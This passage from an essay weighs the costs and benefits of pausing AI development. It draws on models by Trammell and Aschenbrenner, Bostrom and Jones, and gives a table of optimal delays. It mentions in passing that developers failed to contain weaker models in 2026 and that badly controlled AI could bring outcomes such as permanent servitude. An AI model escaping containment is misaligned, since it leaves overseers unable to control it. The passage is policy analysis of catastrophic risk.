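Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of other technological progress. In that case, speeding up other technology reduces a positive chance of long-term survival to zero. Alignment research might fit this example if it mostly needs time. But if researchers can learn little until they have more capable models to study, faster AI progress might speed up alignment research too.

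They say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing stricter regulation sooner. The model also assumes that governments will choose safety sensibly once they are rich enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that risk falls only if humans remain in charge and nothing, such as a failure to coordinate, gets in the way. A race between the United States and China is one such failure.

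In a later draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high. This is a good reason not to freeze all technology, but hardly any advocates of an AI pause want to do that.

### Counting the living and the unborn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential arguments on both sides, which differ in whose lives they include. In the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he considered the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, whereas extinction would lose them all. Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

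Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people alive now. For them, not building superintelligence is also deadly, since about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. If superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everybody was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If it added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

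The 97 per cent figure has attracted the most attention, but like Jones's limits, it comes from comparing going ahead now with never going ahead. Bostrom's timing model is more useful. In it, people wait as long as another year of safety research saves more lives, on average, than are lost to ordinary deaths in that year. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming that future years count as much as present ones.

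| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it makes no progress, people die during the delay without the risk falling. The results change a lot if people care less about the distant future. When the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety research makes no progress, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

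The model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The actual death rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough to be fairly safe for the next decade. Only deaths during a delay count against it, so a short delay should be judged by the current death rate.

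Correcting the death rate changes the results most in the middle of the table. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile on Bostrom's figures only if the risk starts above about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years. On the same assumptions about medicine, Bostrom's method therefore supports a fairly long pause at levels of risk that many researchers find plausible.

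Critics mostly object to leaving out people not yet born. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper favours "abhorrent". In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers pointed out that living people also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and that a count of life-years leaves out those wishes. Others said that badly controlled AI could lead to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever owned it.

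Bostrom answered that the paper works out what follows from one moral view, which is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He also argued that governments already act more as if they cared only about living citizens than as if they weighed all future people equally. That is true, but many positions lie between those two. A government that buries nuclear waste so that it will be safe for centuries gives future people some weight, and giving even a little weight to the whole human future makes extinction much worse than 8 billion ordinary deaths.

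In these models, caring more about the future does not always make a person more cautious. When Jones puts more weight on later generations, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7 to 3 per cent if γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would live longer and more people would be alive at any time. This result again depends on assuming that refusing the gamble today means never getting the medicine. If people could have it a few decades later, a careful planner with a long view would wait.

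Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think democratic governments should not rely on future generations to justify their policy. An argument that gives enormous weight to people who might live millions of years from now would also justify ruinous sacrifices by people today, which voters would never accept. They show that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even figures above use the same kind of analysis. A two-year delay that removed two points of risk would pass in most of the cases even without counting future generations, and counting them would strengthen the argument for it.

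### When to pause, and who pays for it

Bostrom accepts some pauses. In his 2026 paper, he recommends reaching the ability to build superintelligence quickly, then stopping for a few months or years before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers would learn most during that pause, because they could test the actual system and use it in their research. Launching after good test results and waiting after bad ones would work better than setting any fixed date.

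This plan has some advantages over a pause that starts now. Halting too early might use up public patience before the halt could do much good. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, developers might also make a sudden, dangerous advance when it ended. Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent.

But the plan needs somebody to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest and rivals are close behind. A leading company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. The plan also needs developers to keep the finished system safely contained while they study it, and in 2026 several of them failed to contain much weaker models. Supporters of an immediate treaty could reply that governments will not be able to set up inspections in the few weeks after superintelligence becomes possible. Setting up the inspection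 system early but not using it until superintelligence is possible would suit both sides better than either plan alone.

Delay would harm some people more than others. An 80-year-old with cancer may have no chance of living to see a treatment that arrives ten years late, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades and lose little. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should go faster than the averages suggest.

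Jones's model gives a similar result for income. If γ is 2, somebody with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to about 1.7 per cent a year in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Somebody with half that consumption should accept up to 4 per cent, because the extra money would do more for them.

This reasoning assumes that the poor would share in the growth and the old would get the medicine. Neither is certain, but everyone would bear the full risk, including people in countries with no influence over the decision. Old people may not want to take that risk, since many care more about their grandchildren's lives than about a small chance of living for centuries themselves. Bostrom answers that the young also love their parents.

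A ban could do less harm to the sick by exempting medical AI, as Scher and colleagues propose for specialised drug discovery and diagnosis systems. Bostrom doubts that anything short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach billions of people. But he agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. Governments that want a pause therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing at the same time, and that research would be useful even without a pause.
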